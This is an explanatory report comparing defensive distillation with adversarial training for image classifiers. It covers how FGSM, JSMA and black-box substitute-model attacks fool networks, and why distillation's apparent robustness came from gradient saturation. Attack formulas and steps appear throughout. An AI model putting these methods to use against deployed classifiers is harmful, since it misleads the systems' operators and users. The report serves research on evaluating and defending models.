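# Defensive distillation as a defence against adversarial examples, compared with adversarial training

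## Adversarial examples, softmax probabilities and distillation

Defensive distillation and adversarial training are two ways of making a neural network harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that the network misclassifies them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It trains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier network instead of on plain labels. Adversarial training is slightly older and includes adversarial examples, with their correct labels, in training.

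This report compares defensive distillation with adversarial training because *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a 2017 post on OpenAI's website, described them as the only two methods that had so far given a significant defence. The post's six authors included Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, an early developer of adversarial training.

### From an input to class probabilities

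Both methods apply to classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one class from a fixed list. The input is a list of numbers called features. In a greyscale image, each pixel is one feature, with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Much of the early work uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 features. CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, also ten classes) is harder to classify, and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) is harder still.

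The network's layers turn an input $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_N$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and in ordinary use it is 1. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are three classes, with logits 10, 6 and 1:

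| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.982 | 0.407 |
| B | 6 | 0.018 | 0.333 |
| C | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.260 |

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and each one tends to $1/N$ as $T$ grows without limit. The order of the classes never changes, so the network predicts the same class at every temperature. The formula uses only the quotient $z_i/T$, so logits of 200, 120 and 20 at a temperature of 20 give exactly the probabilities in the T = 1 column.

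Training compares these probabilities with a label. A hard label names one class, here (1, 0, 0) for class A. A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as (0.407, 0.333, 0.260). The usual measure of error, or loss, is the cross-entropy, which is the negative of the sum, over all classes, of the label's value times the logarithm of the predicted probability. With a hard label, only the correct class contributes to the sum. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as each of the network's parameters changes. Training moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

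### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to an image that would move it into a class of their choosing while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is intractable for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen class. This worked on every network and image they tried. Changes that a viewer can hardly see made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a range of photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, digits so noisy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, whereas adversarial examples with roughly a sixteenth of that distortion never were.

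"Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature uses three, all of them norms of the difference between the original input and the changed one:

- **L0** counts the features that changed, however large each change is.
- **L2** is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each feature, add up, take the square root.
- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any single feature, however many features changed.

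The perturbation size, epsilon, is the most an attacker may change an input, as measured by a chosen norm. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a perturbation of 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity. Turning 32 pixels from black to white gives 32, 5.7 and 1. The first change is smaller in L2 and L-infinity but much larger in L0, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and epsilon. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

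Attackers also differ in their goals and in what they know about the network. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how hard depends on the class, so Carlini and Wagner report every targeted attack for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only choose inputs and see the outputs. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who have similar training data but not the network.

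### The two attacks a defence had to meet in 2015

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples and derived a quick attack from the explanation. They started with a single linear unit, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If every feature moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The L-infinity size of the change is $\epsilon$ regardless of the number of features, but its effect on the output grows with that number. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the output moves by 3.9, about the gap between the top two logits in the table above.

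Neural networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the same trick should work with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, whereas FGSM keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. It brightens or darkens each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, depending on which raises the loss. The targeted version uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The attack requires one backpropagation pass.

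At an epsilon of 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type that was then among the most accurate) got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the full range from black to white sounds like a lot, but MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people read such images without trouble. On CIFAR-10, an epsilon of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. FGSM is nonetheless a crude attack. As Carlini and Wagner point out, its purpose is speed, and it makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works. A network that withstands it has withstood a single step in a single direction. (The norm here is L-infinity. Papernot and colleagues, in the defensive distillation paper, describe FGSM as minimising Euclidean distance, which is not the constraint Goodfellow and his co-authors set.)

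The other attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), came from the group that proposed defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is an L0 attack, meaning that it tries to change as few input features as possible. It first computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input feature, which has 10 × 784 entries for MNIST. It then uses the Jacobian to build a "saliency map", which scores features by how useful they are for reaching the target class.

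The algorithm considers pixels in pairs. For each pair, it adds up how much brightening both pixels would raise the target class and how much it would raise all the other classes together. A pair qualifies only if the first sum is positive and the second is negative, and its score is the product of the two. Papernot and colleagues used pairs because applying this test to single pixels was too strict. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel passes alone, but the pair passes with sums of 4.5 and −5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits rather than the probabilities because the softmax produces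 extreme derivative values that made the saliency map less reliable.

They ran JSMA on 30,000 MNIST images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn and letting it alter up to 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and took less than a second. Such changes are visible as specks, so the researchers also asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to read the digits. When less than 14.29% of the pixels were altered, participants named about 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for unaltered ones.

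FGSM changes every input feature slightly, while JSMA changes a few features drastically. Both attacks use derivatives to estimate how sensitive the network is to each input feature, and base the perturbation on those estimates.

### Transferability

Adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability, so an attacker often doesn't need the derivatives of the network under attack. In their first paper on the subject, Szegedy and colleagues found that 20.3% of examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with layers of 100 units. Larger random noise never fooled the second network.

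Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found much higher transfer rates with a stronger perturbation, FGSM at an epsilon of 0.3. They trained five neural networks on separate portions of MNIST, and at least 49% of the examples made against any one network fooled each of the others. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the figure was above 94%. Transfer rates varied more between different types of model. Neural networks were the most resistant to examples made against other types, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. Decision trees were the least resistant, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29%.

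Transferability makes black-box attacks practical. The attacker sends inputs to the victim model, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute model on those pairs. The attacker has full access to the substitute, so they can use its gradients to make adversarial examples, which they then submit to the victim. With 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, Papernot and colleagues got a classifier hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96.19% of their adversarial examples, and one hosted by Google to misclassify 88.94%.

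These results show that keeping a network secret protects it less than it seems to, which is why most research on defences assumes a white-box attacker. They also provide a way to test a defence. If a defended network resists direct attack but still fails on examples made against an undefended network, the direct attack merely failed to find wrong predictions that are still there. Carlini and Wagner argue that any proposed defence should have to show that it stops transfer.

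### Distillation

Distillation was originally a method of compressing models, not a defence against attacks. A large network, or an average over many networks (an ensemble), is usually more accurate than a small network, but running it for many users takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher.

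They argue that the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes carry information that a hard label leaves out. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On MNIST, a teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The student can learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s. At a temperature of 1, however, probabilities this small have almost no effect on the loss. At a temperature of 20, the same logits would give the 3 about 50% of the top class's probability and the 7 about 35%, which is enough to affect the student's training.

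Distillation runs the teacher on the training inputs at a high temperature and keeps its probabilities as soft labels. The student is trained to match them, with its softmax at the same temperature. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1 for use. Where the correct labels are available, adding a second loss term for them helps, at a temperature of 1 and usually with a low weight.

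Hinton and colleagues also worked out what the student is matching. Write $z_i$ for the student's logits and $v_i$ for the teacher's, with $q_i$ and $p_i$ for the probabilities that follow from them at temperature $T$. The gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to a student logit is then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i) \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

When $T$ is large compared with the logits and each set of logits averages zero, distillation approximately trains the student to match the teacher's logits. The gradient from the soft labels shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so training on both soft and hard labels requires multiplying the soft-label loss by $T^2$ to keep the two in balance.

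In their MNIST experiment, the teacher, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with layers of 800 units made 146 errors when it learned from hard labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another variant, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 98.6% of the test set's 3s correctly after they raised a single parameter, its bias for that class. It could have learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave that class on images of other digits. The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units per layer, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

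Most developers still use distillation for compression. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. In papers from 2026, "distillation defences" usually refers to a different problem, stopping outsiders from copying a language model by training on its outputs, as in Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

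## How defensive distillation trains a network, and its first results

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015 and presented it in May 2016 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer security conference. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, and the aim is to make the network harder to attack rather than smaller.

FGSM and JSMA, two attacks of the time, both use the network's gradients, and when those are large, a small change to the input changes the output a lot. Papernot and colleagues therefore wanted a smoother network, one whose output changes little near each input, and thought that training on soft labels would produce one.

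### The four steps

The procedure needs only an ordinary training set with hard labels and a choice of temperature, $T$:

1. Train the teacher on the hard labels, with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on the same training inputs, still at temperature $T$, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those inputs and soft labels, again at temperature $T$. This is the distilled network.
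4. Set the distilled network's temperature to 1 and put it into use.

The student never sees the hard labels, although Hinton and colleagues had found that mixing them in helps when the goal is compression.

Both training runs minimise a cross-entropy averaged over the training set $\mathcal{X}$. For the teacher, $F$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(x)\,\log F_i(x)$$

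where $Y(x)$ is the hard label, so only the correct class counts. For the distilled network, $F^d$, the teacher's probabilities take the place of the hard label:

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(x)\,\log F^d_i(x)$$

With soft labels, every class contributes to the sum. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a 7 written so badly that it looks like a 1. The hard label is simply 7, while a teacher might give the image a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. If the student answers 0.98 and 0.02, its loss is 0.02 with the hard label and 1.58 with the soft label. If it answers 0.6 and 0.4, the losses are 0.51 and 0.67, and 0.67 is the lowest possible with that soft label. Being confident about this ambiguous image therefore lowers the student's loss with the hard label but raises it with the soft label.

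The last step returns the temperature from 20 to 1. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that this is done to increase the confidence of the network's predictions. At a temperature of 20, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5. Lowering the temperature to 1 raises that ratio to the 20th power, or about 3,325, so the student, with the same parameters, now gives the image a probability of 0.9997 of being a 7.

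### Why soft labels should make a difference

A hard label contains no information about how the wrong classes should compare with each other. Papernot and colleagues argue that a network that has learned that some 7s resemble 1s should behave more sensibly on inputs near the training data but not in it. They also see a fundamental weakness in training on hard labels, which they say constrains only the output for the correct class and leaves most of the network free to overfit the training data. That claim is overstated, because the softmax forces the probabilities to sum to one, so raising one lowers the others.

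They acknowledge an obvious difficulty with this argument. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's on every input, so perfect training would just reproduce the teacher, and a copy should be no more robust than the original. They answer that training is never perfect, because it has a finite number of examples and can only approximate the best solution, and they report that the distilled network was more robust in practice. They describe their analysis as an initial step, not a definitive argument for the defence.

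Their experiments do not really answer the question either, because they compare the distilled network with an ordinary network trained without distillation. Comparing it with the teacher, also set to temperature 1, would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much the soft labels and the second training run add to the effect of training at a high temperature. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explain that training at a high temperature makes a network's logits larger in proportion to that temperature, and the teacher is trained this way just as the student is.

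### What the method was supposed to cost

Papernot and colleagues set four requirements for a defence:

- It should change the network's architecture as little as possible.
- It should not reduce accuracy. They reject penalties on large weights for this reason, since these make the network underfit.
- It should not slow the network down in use. Extra training time is more acceptable because the developer pays for it once.
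- It should work for inputs fairly close to the training data. Inputs far from it matter less because a person would notice them. But protection against infinitesimal changes alone isn't enough, since real attacks make larger ones.

Defensive distillation meets the first and third requirements by design. The distilled network has the same layers as the ordinary one and does the same amount of computation for each input. All the extra computation is in training, which takes two runs instead of one, plus a single pass through the training set to produce the soft labels. Papernot and colleagues listed "low overhead" as a takeaway in their conference talk. That is reasonable for the small networks they used, though doubling the training computation for a large network would be expensive.

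The method requires a network that ends in a softmax, because the softmax produces the probabilities used as soft labels and includes the temperature as a parameter. Nearly all neural network classifiers met this condition. Carlini and Wagner saw it as an advantage that a developer could apply the method to any feed-forward network with a single retraining step.

Another attraction was that the defender doesn't have to make adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, called this the method's most appealing aspect. Adversarial training requires the defender to choose an attack and run it during training, and the network may learn to resist only that attack. Defensive distillation involves no such choice, so Papernot and McDaniel expected it to depend less on the particular attack.

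### The 2015 experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Each had nine layers: two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, the same three again, two fully connected layers and the softmax. The CIFAR-10 network had more units per layer. Both trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and all calculations used 32-bit numbers because graphics processors handle these quickly. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of MNIST test images and 80.95% of CIFAR-10 test images, which were ordinary results for the time.

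The group used its own attack, JSMA. They picked 100 images at random from each dataset and tried to turn each image into each of the nine other classes, making 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it had not reached the target class after changing 112 features. On MNIST, 112 features are 14.29% of the image, and in the group's earlier study people began to misread the digits beyond that point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the same limit allowed the attacker to change only 3.6% of them.

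They repeated the experiment with networks distilled at different temperatures, and set the temperature back to 1 before every attack.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 2 | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
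| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

These numbers come from the table in the paper and sometimes differ from those in its text. For CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 20, the text says the attack's success rate falls from 89.9% to 16.76%. The values for the two datasets are also swapped where the text describes the level at which the curves flatten, with about 5% given for MNIST and about 0% for CIFAR-10. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion.

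On MNIST, the number of successful attempts fell from 863 out of 900 to 4. Differences at the bottom of the MNIST column mean little, since 1.34% is only 12 attempts. (The rate was back up to 1.45% at a temperature of 50, which the table above omits.) Distillation at a temperature of 1 barely helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than it did without any defence. Training a second network on the first one's outputs was therefore not enough to protect it; the temperature also had to be high.

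Papernot and colleagues expected the benefit to stop growing once the teacher's probabilities were about as even as possible, which with ten classes means 0.1 each. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the top class was 0.72 at a temperature of 1, 0.14 at 20 and 0.11 at 40, so they placed the bend in the curve at about 40. Their explanation seems incomplete at best, because attack success on CIFAR-10 kept falling after that, from 9.34% to 5.11%, even though the probabilities were already almost even.

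### Accuracy and confidence

Distillation hardly changed accuracy. At a temperature of 20, the distilled networks scored 99.05% on MNIST and 81.39% on CIFAR-10, which was slightly better than without distillation on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, errors rose from 49 to 95 out of 10,000 images. Across all temperatures, the largest loss was under 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and 1.37 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, later found a smaller loss when they rebuilt the MNIST network with a slightly lower learning rate. Their network scored 99.4% without distillation and 99.1% with distillation at a temperature of 100.

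Confidence changed much more. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability that the CIFAR-10 network assigned to the correct class, counting each misclassified image as zero. This average rose from 71.85% with distillation at a temperature of 1 to 81.06% at 20. Since the network trained at 20 classified 81.39% of the images correctly, it must have assigned the correct class an average probability of about 99.6% on those images. So the soft labels, which were supposed to make the network spread probability across classes, produced one that almost always puts nearly all of it on a single class in use. On MNIST, they could not see an effect because confidence was already close to 99%.

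### The "robustness" measure

The success rates depend on the limit of 112 features, so Papernot and colleagues also wanted a measure of how far an attacker has to go. They define the robustness of a network as the average, over the inputs it is likely to meet, of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer:

$$\rho_{adv}(F) = E_{\mu}\left[\Delta_{adv}(X, F)\right], \qquad \Delta_{adv}(X,F) = \min_{\delta X}\left\{\|\delta X\| : F(X+\delta X) \neq F(X)\right\}$$

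Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the inputs, and the inequality means that the predicted class changes. (They write "arg min", which would be the perturbation itself, but they average its size.) One can picture $\Delta_{adv}$ as the radius of the largest ball around an input in which the network always gives the same answer. The definition is sensible, and a network with a high value would be hard to attack.

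Nobody can compute robustness exactly for a network of this size, because that would require searching every possible perturbation of every input. Papernot and colleagues therefore estimated it with JSMA. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran the attack against each of the nine incorrect classes and took the smallest number of features it changed, then averaged the results. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of the features (about 12 pixels) without distillation to 13.79% (about 108 pixels) at a temperature of 20. They report this as a 790% increase, although the summary at the start of their evaluation gives the final value as 14.08%. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at a temperature of 50, an increase of 556%.

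The average distortion of 13.79% on MNIST is close to the highest value the experiment could have produced, because JSMA stopped at 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. Failed attempts were probably included in the average at or near that limit, as they were when the group first reported average distortions for JSMA. The attack failed almost 99% of the time, so most of the images would have been counted this way. If so, the average mostly reflects JSMA's failure rate and is a poor measure of how far away the nearest adversarial examples were.

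### The follow-up with FGSM

All of these results concern one attack and one norm, L0. In their short report of July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel extended the evaluation to FGSM, an L-infinity attack. They used the same nine-layer MNIST network and made one adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images, with an epsilon of 0.3, slightly more than the 0.25 Goodfellow and colleagues had used.

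FGSM succeeded against the undefended network 88.03% of the time. Its success rate fell as the temperature rose, to below 1.5% at a temperature of 100. The first paper's distilled MNIST network already misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits at a temperature of 20, so if the count includes such errors, FGSM had almost no effect.

It is surprising that a perturbation shifting every pixel by up to 0.3 had almost no effect. The network may have become extremely robust, or the gradient may no longer have given the attack a usable direction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The report covers only one epsilon and one step per image, and includes no investigation of why the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner published their first attack on defensive distillation in the same month.

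### Would it help an attacker to know?

Papernot and colleagues assume an attacker who has the trained network's parameters, or who can query the network and train a close copy, which is nearly as useful because adversarial examples transfer between networks. In their measurements, distillation shrinks the network's gradients by factors of more than $10^{30}$. Small gradients make it harder to work out which features matter, and they argue that an attacker then has to make larger changes to get the same result. On this reasoning, the defence doesn't depend on secrecy, because knowing about the distillation doesn't make the gradients any larger.

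This would count strongly in the method's favour if it were true, but the experiments did not test it. The attacker had full access to the distilled networks but used JSMA and FGSM much as against ordinary ones. Neither was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

The original version of JSMA took derivatives of the logits, but Carlini and Wagner learned from Papernot and colleagues that their attacks on distilled networks had used the probabilities, the outputs that the change of temperature affects most. An attacker who knew about the distillation would have had good reason to use something else, or to raise the temperature again before computing gradients. Switching back to the logits is not enough by itself, because Carlini and Wagner found that the original JSMA also fails on distilled networks, for a different reason. Papernot and colleagues also did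 not try adversarial examples made against the undefended network, even though they cite transferability as the reason for assuming such a capable attacker. They left other attacks and other norms to future work.

The robustness estimates have the same weakness. Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to evaluate a network's robustness. One is to prove a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but this is much harder and in practice had always required approximations. The other is to attack the network, which can only give an upper bound. If JSMA fools a network by changing 30 pixels, the smallest perturbation that works is at most 30 pixels, and a better attack may need only 10. The bound is therefore informative only when the attack is strong, and an attack that often fails reveals very little about robustness. When JSMA failed on an image against all nine targets,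 it gave no upper bound at all. It stopped at 112 pixels, and there could still have been an adversarial example a few pixels away from the original image.

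## Why smoother outputs were expected to help, and why they did not

The JSMA and FGSM tests could not distinguish a robust network from one that was merely difficult to attack with those methods, so the case for defensive distillation depended heavily on theory. Papernot and colleagues based their argument on the derivatives of the softmax, the dangers of overconfidence and a theorem from learning theory.

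### The derivative of the softmax

The Jacobian of a network's probabilities measures its sensitivity to its input. It gives the rate at which each probability changes as each feature changes. Gu and Rigazio had already tried to make these derivatives small by adding a penalty on the Jacobian to the training loss, but such penalties take a lot of computation. According to *SoK*, a 2016 survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, this one also greatly reduced what the network could learn. A high softmax temperature seemed to offer a way to make the derivatives small with less computation.

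Write $g = \sum_l e^{z_l/T}$, so that the probability of class $i$ is $F_i = e^{z_i/T}/g$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{g^2}\left(\frac{\partial e^{z_i/T}}{\partial x_j}\,g - e^{z_i/T}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

Differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of $1/T$, because $\partial e^{z_i/T}/\partial x_j = \frac{1}{T}e^{z_i/T}\,\partial z_i/\partial x_j$. Collecting terms,

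$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_{l} F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The bracket compares how fast feature $j$ raises the logit of class $i$ with how fast it raises the logits on average, weighting each class by its probability. Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both because of the factor $1/T$ in front and because the logits are divided by $T$ inside the exponentials.

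Raising the temperature makes the softmax less sensitive to its input than it was at $T = 1$ only if $T$ is large enough for the size of the logits. A confident softmax hardly responds to its input, so raising the temperature at first makes it more responsive. If the logits of two classes differ by 5, the derivative of the top probability $F$ with respect to that gap is $F(1-F)/T$, which is 0.007 at a temperature of 1, 0.035 at 2, and 0.012 at 20. It drops below its starting value only at temperatures above about 37. With a gap of 10, the derivative is still some 50 times larger at a temperature of 100 than at 1.

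The words "for fixed logits" turn out to matter more, because training does not hold the logits fixed.

### Overconfidence and stability

Papernot and colleagues also argue that hard labels make a network overconfident. In their example, an 8 contains shapes typical of a 3, but the hard label still pushes the probability of a 3 to zero. They expected a student trained on soft labels to fit the training data less tightly.

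They also cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including one that resists adversarial examples. They hypothesise that distillation steers training towards such a function. Goodfellow and colleagues had cited the same theorem earlier, but noted that it does not establish whether a training algorithm will find the function.

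The argument from learning theory uses a result by Shalev-Shwartz and co-workers. A learning rule $A$ turns a training set $S$ of $n$ examples into a model $A(S)$. The rule is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss on any labelled input $z$:

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\varepsilon(n)$, which is unrelated to perturbation size, falls to zero as $n$ grows. If the rule is stable and its average training loss comes within $\varepsilon(n)$ of the lowest possible, it generalises, meaning its expected loss on new inputs approaches the lowest that any model of that type can reach.

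Papernot and colleagues argue that distillation meets both conditions. The student's training minimises the average loss by design. For stability, they argue that teachers trained on $S$ and on $S'$ produce nearly identical soft labels at a suitable temperature.

Soft labels at a high temperature are nearly identical even when the teachers that produce them disagree. Logits of 10, 6 and 1 give probabilities of 0.407, 0.333 and 0.260 at a temperature of 20. A teacher with the first two logits swapped predicts a different class, but none of its probabilities differs by more than 0.074. At a temperature of 100, the largest difference is 0.014. The labels are close because the temperature flattens them, so their closeness doesn't show that students trained on them would make similar predictions, especially once the temperature returns to 1 and small differences become large again.

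Even a valid proof of generalisation would not have covered adversarial examples, because the theorem concerns the expected loss on inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker does not draw inputs at random. The *SoK* survey, two of whose authors had proposed defensive distillation, acknowledges that guarantees on expected loss have this limitation in general. A classifier can be wrong throughout the improbable regions of its input space and still have a high test accuracy, and an adversary may exploit those regions.

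Papernot and colleagues write that they "did not strictly prove" that the distilled network generalises better. They knew of no good learnability results for deep networks, and training one is a non-convex problem, so nobody can guarantee that training reaches the best solution.

### The return to a temperature of 1

A larger gap in the argument is that the factor $1/T$ applies while the softmax runs at temperature $T$ during training, but the finished network runs at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues argue intuitively that the low sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training", and that lowering the temperature changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes. They say that this step needs further formal analysis.

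Training at a high temperature $T$ doesn't require a smoother network, because an ordinary network with a scaled-up last layer fits the labels equally well. The training loss depends on the logits only through $z/T$. Suppose ordinary training, at a temperature of 1, produces a network with logits $z$. Multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by $T$ changes the logits to $Tz$, so at temperature $T$ the new network gives the same probabilities and the same loss as the old one did at 1. The derivatives of the logits are also $T$ times larger, which cancels the factor $1/T$ in the Jacobian. When the temperature returns to 1, that factor disappears and the large logits remain.

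The temperature never changes the order of the classes, which counts against the defence because it means the temperature can't move the decision boundary. It therefore can't change the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, which is how Papernot and colleagues had defined robustness.

To check whether the logits of a real network grow in this way, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks with and without defensive distillation and compared the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). The mean was 5.8 without distillation (standard deviation 6.4) and 482 with distillation at a temperature of 100 (standard deviation 457), which is 83 times as large.

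At a temperature of 1, logits this large saturate the softmax. Each wrong class receives a tiny probability $p$ and the top class receives $1 - 9p$. Carlini and Wagner report that $p is usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the gradient also becomes zero. Katzir and Elovici give the same account and note that the softmax then resembles a hard maximum, which assigns one to the largest logit and zero to the rest.

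### A two-class example

A linear classifier with three features can show how saturation affects robustness. The gap between its logits for classes A and B is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$. For the input $(2, -0.5, 1)$, the gap is $4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5$, so the classifier assigns A a probability of 0.993.

The most efficient L-infinity attack moves every feature by the same amount, $\epsilon$, against the sign of its weight. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds this direction exactly. Each unit of $\epsilon$ lowers the gap by $2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5$, so the gap reaches zero at $\epsilon = 5/3.5 \approx 1.43$, and any larger $\epsilon$ flips the class.

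In the ideal case, training at a temperature of 100 would multiply all the weights by 100, and the classifier is then run at a temperature of 1.

| | Original weights | Weights × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 500 |
| Probability of class B | 0.007 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Largest derivative of A's probability at the input | 0.013 | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹⁵ |
| Largest derivative at the decision boundary | 0.5 | 50 |
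| Smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The gap and the effect of each unit of $\epsilon$ have both grown a hundredfold, so their ratio, 500/350, is still 1.43. But the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a gradient of $10^{-215}$ as zero. FGSM takes the sign of that gradient, gets zero, and returns the input unchanged. The protection here comes entirely from the number format, because the 64-bit format extends to about $10^{-324}$, so a careful calculation in 64 bits would keep the gradient and FGSM would again move the input in the right direction.

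Multiplying the weights made the classifier's output flatter almost up to the boundary, but a hundred times steeper at the boundary itself. With $\epsilon$ at 1.2, most of the way to the boundary, the original classifier's probability for A has fallen to 0.69, so an attacker can tell that the answer is about to change. The scaled classifier's probability is still within $10^{-34}$ of one.

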